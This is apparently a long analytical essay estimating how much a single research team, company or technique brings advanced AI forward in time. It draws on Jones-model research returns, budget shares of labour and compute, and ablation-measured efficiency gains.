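In a separate debate later in 2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. The critic based this mainly on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a competitor. Few other companies were near the frontier at the time, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken longer over each release.

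The critic's opponent doubted that releasing a product earlier would bring advanced AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working, and the companies that mattered most already had enough money to go at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, so regulation might have been delayed too.

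The critic replied that three months was if anything a lower bound, because earlier products attract money and talent, which lead to still earlier products. The opponent could not see how this would work if the same demonstrations and investment were going to happen anyway. If every later event happens at most three months earlier, AI also arrives at most three months earlier. For the speedup to exceed three months, the early start would have to make progress faster than it would otherwise have been at the same stage of development, for example by bringing in companies that would never have competed without it.

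The same reasoning helps check the estimates for ChatGPT. Christiano thought the gap between what the public believed about language models and what the models could do would probably have closed by the time GPT-4 came out, even without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would still have come out on that date and set off the same investment, ChatGPT brought the investment forward by 15 weeks. It probably brought AI forward by much less, since research was already under way. Even the lower end of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would require more than half of the shift in investment to carry over into the arrival of AGI.

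That is hard to believe unless ChatGPT also made the race permanently faster, which it may have done. ChatGPT had already built an audience for GPT-4, and nobody knows how much attention GPT-4 would have attracted as OpenAI's first popular chatbot.

### How much weight the guesses can bear

Both men had reasons to favour their own answers. Christiano was judging the harm done by his own work, while Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI and now felt vindicated. A commenter on *A Note About Differential Technological Development*, a post about whether research does more for safety than for capabilities, warned that the reasoning in such cases is loose enough to support any conclusion. People will then tend to conclude that their own work does more good than harm, and a critic could conclude the opposite about somebody else's work.

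Even people who know the field well can get the numbers wrong. Christiano recalled that his early schedules for applying RLHF to language models had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He had also expected some follow-up techniques to start working on models about a hundredth the size they actually needed. He could eventually check these forecasts about his own research against what happened. Nobody can check a guess about how much later AGI would have arrived without ChatGPT, so even an expert who makes many such guesses never learns whether they tend to be too high or too low.

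Still, most people who argue about speed-ups don't offer any figures. Christiano complained that he had seen no reasonable rough calculations to support the safety community's emphasis on avoiding capabilities progress. In his view, a project's contribution to safety has to exceed the time lost by speeding up AI, multiplied by some value placed on that time. Applying this test requires at least a rough estimate of the time lost.

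Both sides of the debate have made claims about timelines with little calculation of the size of the effect. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that people who avoid AI work to slow AI progress gain only a minor delay and greatly set back safety, but it leaves readers to judge the size of the delay. In another essay, a critic of the AI companies claimed that safety researchers had shortened timelines so much that nothing else they did could compensate. The critic relied more on the direction of the effect than on a calculation of its size.

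By comparison, the 2023 argument was informative. One side began by calling an estimate totally unreasonable, but the two sides' estimates ended up only a few weeks apart after they found that they meant different things by "AI investment". They also identified the weight on AGI money as a number worth investigating. Their estimates agreed to within a factor of about five, but this is weak confirmation because Habryka gave his after seeing Christiano's, which was one to four weeks, and both used the same guess for total investment.

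Later events have not fully settled the dispute. In February 2023 Reuters reported a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, faster than any earlier consumer application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. That was a fair response to a surprising result, but the number of users doesn't show how much of the investment would have come anyway. AI investment has since grown enormously and Google has become one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, but both could have happened a few months later without ChatGPT.

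The spread of RLHF to other companies is similarly ambiguous. Christiano had said that they were bound to adopt it sooner or later, but after November 2022 they could see how well it had worked for OpenAI. The guesses used to calculate the totals are easier to check. For instance, economists have data from other industries on how output responds to effort, which could help check whether 10 per cent more researchers would speed up progress by 3 per cent.

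## How progress responds to more research effort

Christiano's guess about the effect of 10 per cent more researchers is an estimate of an elasticity, and economists have estimated similar elasticities in other industries for decades. They usually start from Charles Jones's model of innovation, which separates the effect of duplicated effort from the effect of new ideas getting harder to find, while a single guess combines them.

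### The Jones model

With research effort, R, in place of labour alone, the model's equation is:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant, and R includes both people and the computers on which they run experiments.

The duplication parameter, λ, is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up today if effort rises by one per cent today. Doubling effort doubles the pace if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because some of the extra researchers test ideas that others are already testing or have to wait for results they need. With 10 per cent more effort and λ = 0.5, algorithms improve 4.9 per cent faster, but overall progress is only 2.1 per cent faster because growth in training compute is unaffected. With λ = 1, overall progress is 4.2 per cent faster. Christiano's 3 per cent corresponds to a λ of about 0.7, or somewhat more because he was considering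 extra people without extra computers.

The other parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A rises by one per cent, the same effort makes A grow β per cent more slowly. If β is 0.42 and research effort stays constant, growth is 37 per cent slower by the time A has tripled.

There is good evidence for this second effect outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They find that in many areas the number of researchers has risen substantially while their productivity has fallen sharply. In computer chips, research productivity fell by about 6 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, halving every 12 years. Clancy reviews the debate that followed in an OECD essay with the same title, and finds considerable agreement about the data, though the argument is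 intense.

By the same measure, productivity in AI research is falling much faster, and progress looks steady only because the field has grown so quickly. If A triples every year and effort has to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep that up, each unit of effort contributes 60 per cent less to the growth rate than it did a year before.

### Returns in the long run

For A to grow at a steady rate, the rise in R^λ has to exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). This requires

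λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. If effort is permanently one per cent higher, algorithms at first improve λ per cent faster, so A moves ahead of where it would have been. This lead makes further ideas harder to find, which slows growth again, and the lead stops widening once it reaches r per cent.

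Most people who estimate r want to know whether progress would accelerate without further help if AI systems did all the research on their successors. Under certain assumptions it would if r is above one, so they care a lot about whether their estimates are above or below one. That threshold has no special meaning for a team of five, because the only difference between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 is that a lead erodes a little faster at 0.9.

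### Estimates of r for AI

Economists used to estimate research returns mainly by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs, as in the last equation. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) proposes two other approaches, based on models with random variation, to avoid problems with this ratio. It also summarises two earlier meta-analyses. One found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, consistent with λ well below one.

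In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used one of these statistical methods to estimate r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in the relevant subjects. For output, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each subfield, so they assumed that efficiency had grown at that rate throughout. They used Bayesian inference, which begins with a wide range of possible parameter values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

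Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the 90 per cent intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above one.

Papers are an odd measure of effort at companies that publish little, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's compute and staff. From late 2022, its compute grew by about 1.3 log units a year and its staff by 0.85. Compute took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, and if a company spends sensibly, an input's share of the budget approximates its elasticity. Weighting the two inputs by their budget shares, effort grew by 1.15 log units a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1, so r is about 0.96.

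Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same estimate from a similar ratio. They note that staff numbers, chips and A have all roughly tripled each year, which puts r at one. Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Forethought uses a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, but it has already adjusted these figures for shortages of experimental compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter, so they measure something different.

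The agreement among the estimates near one is weaker evidence than it seems, because the OpenAI calculation and the one by Cunningham and colleagues both use a tripling of A each year as the numerator. If effort triples each year, a true growth rate of 6x for A would imply r = 1.6, and Ho's more recent guess of 10x would imply r = 2.1. The denominator, growth in research effort, is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this out of their calculation because nobody outside the company knows how much of the budget it represents, and because their figure for A describes an earlier period.

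Counts of research effort can also miss contributions from other fields and institutions. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and draw heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff misses the academics whose papers its researchers use. Leaving people out does not bias the estimate of r if their numbers grow at the same rate as everybody else's. But universities have probably expanded more slowly than the companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. In the share method, by contrast, the size of the field matters a great deal, while its growth hardly matters within a single year.

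### Compute grew at the same time

Leaving out computing power biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of chips available per researcher at OpenAI grew. Measuring effort by staff numbers alone gives r = 1.1/0.85 ≈ 1.3, while including compute gives 0.96. The staff-only estimate is higher because it counts progress made possible by extra experiments as the result of extra staff. Measuring effort by counting papers may have the same flaw, because a paper in 2024 could draw on far larger experiments than one in 2014.

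Growth in training compute can also inflate the measured growth of A, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Chan and colleagues conclude that estimates of r are therefore too high for a world where compute is scarce.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as A is below the amount of training compute available. If compute then stopped growing, capabilities would stall however good the algorithms became. A team that invented a method useful only at ten times today's scale would not speed up progress until somebody could afford to train at that scale.

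But the history may partly reflect what developers chose to look for. They expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well in large training runs and little reason to look for ones that help in small runs. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that help in small runs and find more than the record so far suggests. Nobody has separated the two explanations, so it would be rash to correct r downwards by any particular amount.

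### Why r leaves duplication unknown

The effect of a one-year project depends on λ and β separately, but r gives only their ratio. For example, r is about 1.2 both in a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.42 and in one with λ = 1 and β = 0.83. If effort grows smoothly at 2.5x a year, efficiency (A) can triple every year in both fields, and even perfect records of effort and efficiency would not be enough to tell the fields apart.

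The two fields would differ if effort changed suddenly. Suppose the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute both doubled overnight. Algorithmic progress would become 41 per cent faster in the first field and 100 per cent faster in the second. The boost would fade more quickly in the second, and eventually A in both fields would be about 2.3 times what it would have been without the doubling. Estimating λ therefore requires a sudden change in effort and a good record of efficiency over the following months. AI research has grown too steadily, and the record of its efficiency is too coarse, for such an estimate.

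Ho and Whitfill accept that their data can't determine λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues give Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over the three subfields, as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes each one about 30 per cent more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above one unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable. That hope seems reasonable, but the 1.40 figure should then not be used in a calculation about five people.

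Surveying the managers of research teams would be an easier way to get evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer to the last question gives λ almost directly. If managers expected to go 41 per cent faster with both doubled, λ would be 0.5. Until someone does the survey, 0.5 is only a round number that fits the meta-analysis of other research.

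### How a one-year push fades

To find the effect of a temporary contribution, compare two histories that differ only in whether a team worked for one year. Let x be the difference in log A between them and g the growth rate of A in log units. During the team's year,

rate of change of x = g × (λ × s − β × x)

The term λ × s is the boost from the team's share of effort, and β × x is the slowdown from having already used up some ideas. When the year is over, s drops to zero and only the penalty remains, so the lead shrinks exponentially:

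lead after t more years = lead at the start × e^(−β × g × t)

For the team of five, s is 0.001 and g is 1.10. With λ = 0.5, a year's work raises A by 0.5 × 0.001 × 1.10 = 0.00055, or 0.055 per cent. Dividing by g turns this into 0.0005 years, or 4.4 hours of algorithmic progress. This is half the 8.8 hours from the simple share method, because λ is a half. Training compute is growing as well, so a milestone reached at that point would come forward by 1.9 hours. (These figures ignore the erosion that takes place during the year itself. Including it lowers the 4.4 hours to 3.5.)

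If r is 1.2, then β is 0.5 ÷ 1.2 = 0.42, and the lead shrinks at a rate of 0.42 × 1.10 = 0.46 a year. Half of the lead is gone after 1.5 years and three-quarters after three years, so a milestone three years after the project would arrive 28 minutes sooner.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. The last two columns account for growth in training compute, and none of the figures accounts for replaceability.

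| λ | r | Lead after the team's year, in algorithmic progress | Half-life of the lead | Speed-up for a milestone 3 years later | Speed-up for a milestone 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.4 hours | 1.5 years | 28 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 hours | 2.4 years | 47 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| 1 | 1 | 8.8 hours | 7.6 months | 8 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.2 hours | 3.0 years | 28 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
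| 1 | 1.2 | 8.8 hours | 9.1 months | 14 minutes | 1.4 seconds |

The team has the smallest effect on a distant milestone when there is no duplication, because a growing field then makes up for the team's absence soonest. Tadepalli shows that A^β grows in line with the total of all research ever done, adjusted for duplication. The team adds a fixed amount to this total, while the field adds more each year. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, the field adds to the total four times as fast after three years as it did during the team's year, so it could make up for the team's absence in a quarter of the time. Without duplication, the field's yearly additions would grow even faster.

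A lead therefore erodes at λ times the growth rate of research effort. This formula is more convenient than the one with β because it doesn't depend on the disputed growth rate of A. With λ = 0.5, a lead's half-life is 2.0 years if effort doubles every year and 1.3 years if it triples. For chips, where the effort needed to keep up the pace grew by about 6 per cent a year, the half-life would have been 12 years even with λ = 1. The r of 1.9 in the table implies that effort in AI grows only 1.8x a year, slower than either staff or computing has recently grown at the leading companies. For work done at such a company, I would trust the row with r = 1.2 more.

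The ten-year column should carry less weight than the three-year one, because it assumes that research effort keeps growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade, or almost 10,000-fold in all. Money, chips and people would run short well before that. At the opposite extreme, if research effort stopped growing as soon as the team disbanded, algorithmic progress would slow, the rest of the field would get no better at catching up, and a milestone three years later would arrive 62 minutes sooner instead of 28. If AI systems make research effort grow faster than in the past, leads will shrink faster than the table implies.

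### From the whole field to one team

The historical estimates are most directly useful for a permanent change in effort, because the long-run effect depends on r and not on λ. Suppose an organisation always supplies 0.1 per cent of research effort. With r = 1.2, A is eventually 0.12 per cent higher than it would be without the organisation, so every later milestone arrives about four hours sooner. Under the simple share method, the gain would instead grow by 8.8 hours for each year the organisation existed, without limit.

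By the same calculation, if a company has long supplied a tenth of all research effort, AI is 18 days ahead of where it would be without the company at r = 1.2, and 28 days ahead at r = 1.9. For research effort alone to put AI three months ahead, the low end of the critic's guess about Anthropic, the company would have to supply about 40 per cent of the field's total at r = 1.2. An effect that large would therefore have to come mostly from competition and investment, as the critic supposed.

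A regression on thousands of papers, like a headcount, averages over researchers whose contributions are very unequal, and this is a weakness when applying either to one team. The regression also doesn't account for which inputs the team brings. Part of R is experimental compute, so a team that brings no computers raises R by less than its share of the staff.

The model also treats ideas as interchangeable, representing progress as a quantity that gets harder to add to rather than as particular inventions. In reality, another group may publish the team's result a month later, erasing nearly all of the lead at once, or nobody else may think of it for ten years. The smooth decay in the table is best read as an average over many such cases. It partly overlaps with the replaceability discount, because both allow for other researchers finding what the team would have found. Someone who takes off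 80 per cent because rivals would soon have had the same idea, and then another 75 per cent for three years of erosion, may be subtracting some of the same work twice.

Some common objections to the Jones model matter less for small contributions than in the debate over automated research, where people usually use the model. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists built it for economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and that it has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) adds a parameter for such a limit. These are serious problems for predicting what a million automated researchers would do, but five extra people in a field of 5,000 barely change the amount of parallel work. An equation that fits the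 field as it is should therefore be a tolerable guide to their average effect.

For a milestone three years away, the choice of λ and r still changes the estimate by a factor of about six, from 8 to 47 minutes in the table. This is a smaller effect than that of choosing whom to count as part of the field, which changes the estimate by a factor of sixty.

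## What one more researcher adds when experiments need compute

The team of five adds to the field's staff but not to its chips. Researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works until they have trained models with and without it, and a serious test may occupy thousands of chips. The team has to share the existing chips with everyone else, so it raises research effort by less than its 0.1 per cent share of the staff. Economists can work out how much less from a laboratory's budget, provided it spends its money sensibly.

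### Inferring the value of labour from a budget

Suppose a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research, and spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on chips for experiments. An extra million dollars must then buy the same amount of research whether it goes to salaries or chips, because otherwise the laboratory could get more research for the same money by moving some from one to the other. Hiring one per cent more staff costs $10 million, which is a third of one per cent of the whole budget, so it adds as much research as raising all spending by a third of one per cent. The elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is therefore one third, the same as labour's share of spending.

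In symbols, let R be research effort, L labour at wage w, and E experimental compute at price p. A laboratory that minimises its costs chooses L and E so that

(∂R/∂L) ÷ w = (∂R/∂E) ÷ p

The elasticity with respect to labour is (∂R/∂L) × L ÷ R, so the elasticities for labour and compute are in the same proportion as the bills, wL and pE. If doubling both inputs doubles R, the elasticities also add up to one, which gives

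elasticity of R with respect to L = wL ÷ (wL + pE)

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs. They note that R can be assumed to double without loss of generality, because R is only an index. The duplication parameter, λ, accounts for crowding separately.

The team's share of the field's labour, multiplied by labour's share of spending, equals the team's pay divided by the field's total research budget, so the product can be calculated from those two figures alone. Where pay reflects ability, this is better than counting researchers, because someone who earns ten times the average counts ten times as much.

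The argument assumes that a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, and AI companies often can't. Anthropic has consistently had less compute than its customers wanted, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to its filing as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For a company in that position, the next chip is probably worth more than it costs, so labour's elasticity is below its share of spending. If an extra dollar of chips adds twice as much to research as an extra dollar of salaries, a labour share of one third corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. The error could also go the other way, because even high salaries may not attract more people of the same quality. If an extra dollar of salaries adds twice as much as an extra dollar of chips, the elasticity is 0.5.

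Companies can also misjudge what they need. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares then reflect what a company believes each input is worth, which is still useful evidence.

### What AI companies spend

The usual figure of one third for labour comes from a 2024 study of the cost of training frontier models. Ho and Whitfill's budget for OpenAI is similar, with about two-thirds going to compute. Epoch AI has since broken down the spending of three companies, including two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

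| Company and period | Staff | R&D compute | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at most $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | at most 41% |

The Anthropic row is much less reliable. Its first figure combines staff with other costs, and both figures come from press reports of the company's own projections. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports higher spending, with operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. That leaves $5.3 billion for staff, marketing and everything else, so 41 per cent may not be an upper limit.

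R&D compute also includes the final training runs that produce released models. These don't belong in research effort, because the speed-up formula already counts them as training compute, but they are a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 at $5 billion, using press reports of documents that the company had shared with investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the research figure. Final runs for released models cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

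The pattern is similar at Z.ai and MiniMax. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 12 per cent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. Removing those runs from the table raises labour's share to about 30 per cent at both companies. But the staff column includes pay for all employees, even salespeople. If only half of that pay went to researchers, labour's share would be about 18 per cent.

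Labour's share of the budget has probably fallen since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that total compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, while staff numbers had been growing two- to threefold. If labour starts at a third of the budget, and its cost grows 2.5x in a year while compute spending grows 4x, its share falls to 24 per cent, though higher pay per person could prevent this.

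Coding agents are now a third input, alongside people and experiments. OpenAI researchers' spending on them was doubling roughly every month in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year. Outsiders don't know what fraction of research budgets goes to agents, so they can't say how much this spending reduces labour's share.

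### The team's estimate falls to 37 minutes

With one third for labour, a λ of 0.5 for duplication and 42 per cent for the algorithmic part of progress, the estimate for the team of five becomes

8.8 hours × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.62 hours, or about 37 minutes

This is the speed-up at the end of the team's year, before any of it erodes. For a milestone three years later, the earlier figure of 28 minutes falls to about nine minutes.

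Even 37 minutes is probably too high, given the latest spending figures. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use, and OpenAI projected $9 billion for 2025. Labour would make up a third of a budget that includes this $21 billion only if each of the field's 5,000 researchers cost $2.1 million a year. If they cost $1 million each, labour's share is 19 per cent and the team's speed-up is about 21 minutes. This check is rough because it combines two years, leaves out other companies, and counts some compute not used for experiments.

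The calculation also treats the team's salaries as extra money. If the laboratory has a fixed research budget, it has to give up some compute to pay the team. If it was already using the least-cost mix of researchers and compute, the lost experiments would have been worth as much as the new researchers, and the speed-up is roughly zero. The team then brings AI forward only if its members are worth more than the laboratory pays them. If the laboratory instead buys the usual amount of compute for each new researcher, research effort rises in proportion to staff and the speed-up is 1.9 hours, although most of that comes from the added compute.

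### Whether researchers can replace chips

More researchers might make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully or testing more ideas on small models first. But somebody eventually has to check whether an idea works at scale. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and a large increase in labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually holds back research. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

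Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58 from this data, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

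Their other version measures compute by the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. As those models grew, each such experiment needed more chips, so its cost rose faster than wages even though computing became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments. In this version σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

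The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Calculating compute prices a different way lowers the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one.

The weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is the measure of research compute. They had no record of it, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, but it may well have changed between 2014 and 2024.

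The assumption that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute is especially damaging to the version based on large experiments, because it holds the number of experiments constant. The estimate of σ then depends on how headcount moved with prices and training compute, not on any evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong. They also have a reason to doubt the baseline, since adding training compute changed the result, which should not happen if the baseline is correct. But because of the fixed fraction, the result could have changed even if the baseline were correct.

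Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents in place of extra people to save money. Tadepalli excludes experimental compute from his model and leaves the question for later work.

For a team of five, the answer makes almost no difference as long as researchers can partly replace experiments. The table shows how research effort changes when compute stays fixed and labour's elasticity starts at one third.

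| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.1% more researchers | Twice as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.033% more effort | 30% more | 20 times as much |
| 1 | 0.033% more effort | 26% more | 4.6 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.033% more effort | 20% more | 1.5 times as much |

If σ were exactly zero, the team would have no effect unless it brought compute, so every entry would be "no change". That seems too extreme, since careful researchers can surely get somewhat more out of the same chips.

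### What a compute slowdown would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how fast time horizons would grow if compute grew more slowly. Their main model treats experimental compute as the only input to research, an assumption they consider plausible and mathematically convenient. In this model, an extra researcher adds nothing, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, they project that AI will first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the past trend would imply.

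When Whitfill and colleagues add labour in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Halving staff growth as well would bring the cut back to 50 per cent, so staff growth accounts for only about a tenth of time-horizon growth. Even a tenth may be too high, because they seem to have swapped the weights for labour and compute. They give labour a weight of 0.67 and cite Ho and Whitfill, but in Ho and Whitfill's budget about that share went to compute. If labour's weight is one third, halving compute growth alone cuts time-horizon growth by about 47 per cent, and staff growth accounts for roughly 6 per cent of it.

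Staff numbers contributed little partly because they grew only 1.6x a year in this calculation, more slowly than compute, so their small contribution doesn't show that an extra person has almost no effect. With the corrected weights, a permanent one per cent increase in staff eventually raises effective compute by about 0.3 per cent. A permanent team of five in a field of 5,000 would therefore put AI ahead by about an hour. One per cent more compute for both experiments and training raises effective compute by 1.6 per cent.

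### A company with slower researchers

A thought experiment from an online debate about automated research suggests that labour matters much more. It compares an AI company that has 4,000 researchers and ten million chips with a rival that has the same chips but only 800 researchers, who think 50 times more slowly and are no better than today's median researcher. Its author guessed that the rival would make at most a tenth as much progress in a year.

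The rival has 250 times less labour, even before allowing for quality. With σ = 1, a labour share of one third and λ = 0.5, it would still make 40 per cent as much progress. Anyone who finds 10 per cent more believable has to think either that losing labour reduces progress more than those values imply, or that slow thinking reduces it more than a small staff does.

The author also argued that gains should mirror losses, because there is nothing special about the speed or skill of today's researchers. On that view, a company with 50 times as many researchers, each 50 times faster and as good as the best people alive, would progress at least ten times faster, and probably about 20 times. But gains and losses need not be symmetrical. If σ is 0.5, a company with 250 times less labour progresses about nine times more slowly, because it can't make good use of its chips, while one with 250 times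 more labour progresses only 22 per cent faster, because chips are then scarce.

It would be a strange coincidence if extra research labour stopped helping just above its present level, and history gives some reason to doubt that it would. By one participant's estimate, experimental compute has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If people and chips were strong complements, the shortage of people should be an extreme bottleneck by now. Companies should also be spending a smaller share of their money on chips as chips get cheaper, but they are spending a larger share.

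The best reply is that the number of experiments near the frontier has grown much less than raw compute, because the largest models have grown too. Companies then have to spend more on chips just to run the same number of large experiments. If so, compute could still be a bottleneck, but this reply also implies that the slow researchers would have no use for more chips. They could presumably use them to search automatically through many designs.

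Other participants objected that companies have adapted their methods to the present mix of people and chips. A company that suddenly lost most of its labour would do worse than one that had always been short of people and had automated more of its experiments.

These arguments concern changes in labour of a hundredfold or more. People on either side could accept the estimate of 37 minutes for the team of five, because adding 0.1 per cent to the staff hardly changes the mix of labour and compute and needs no new methods. The thought experiment is more relevant to exceptional individuals, since the slow company has no above-median researchers.

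### Contributors who bring compute or use none

A university group or start-up with its own chips adds both labour and compute. If it has as much compute per researcher as the field does on average, five people bring AI forward by 1.9 hours. With labour at a third of spending, those chips cost twice as much as the people. With ten times the average compute per person, the speed-up is about 13 hours, nearly all of it from the chips, so a donor who gave the same chips to a laboratory without adding staff would have almost the same effect.

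This is true only if the chips are new to frontier research. If the group rents them from a cloud company that would otherwise have rented them to OpenAI, the field has no more compute than before. In that case, the group adds its labour, plus or minus any difference between how well it and OpenAI would use the chips.

The compute shortage also limits what a theorist who runs no experiments can add. If a laboratory tests the theorist's proposal, it uses chips that it would have used to test another idea. The gain is the difference in value between the two ideas, so the proposal adds nothing if it is no better than the one it displaces.

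Theory is more valuable when it reduces the number of large experiments other people need. For example, a better way to predict a large model's behaviour from small ones lets a laboratory learn more from the same chips. If such a method helped the whole field as much as one per cent more experimental compute, a year of using it would bring AI forward by about 12 hours, even if its inventor never trained a model.

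## Measured gains from single techniques

The estimates so far start from a contributor's effort. Once a technique exists, researchers can start from its results instead. They train models with and without the technique and compare how much compute each version needs to perform equally well. The ratio is the technique's compute-equivalent gain. They usually measure performance by the model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

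Converting a gain to time takes the same division as before:

gross speed-up in days = 365 × ln(gain) ÷ 2.60

The formula gives 1.4 days for a one per cent saving, about 13 days for a 1.1-fold gain and 97 days for a twofold gain. These figures assume that every frontier developer adopts the technique, and they apply before any of the lead is lost. The formula leaves out a smaller benefit: making training more efficient also makes experiments more efficient.

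Such comparisons predate language models. To measure progress in linear programming, a mathematical method for allocating limited resources, researchers compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020. Better algorithms had made the solvers about nine times faster, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues applied compute-equivalent gains to AI in a paper on improving models without expensive retraining. A year later, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that training methods had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from a statistical fit to published results, so it did not show which inventions were responsible.

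### Taking a modern model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments to identify the inventions responsible for that progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retrained the model. Such experiments are called ablations. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each version, because a setting that suits one design can handicap another. The table gives their results and how long progress at today's pace would take to produce an equal gain.

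| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Gross speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best schedule for changing the learning rate during training | less than 1.05 | less than 7 days |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions used inside each layer | 1.17 | 22 days |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 | 51 days |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the rule for updating parameters | 1.67 | 72 days |
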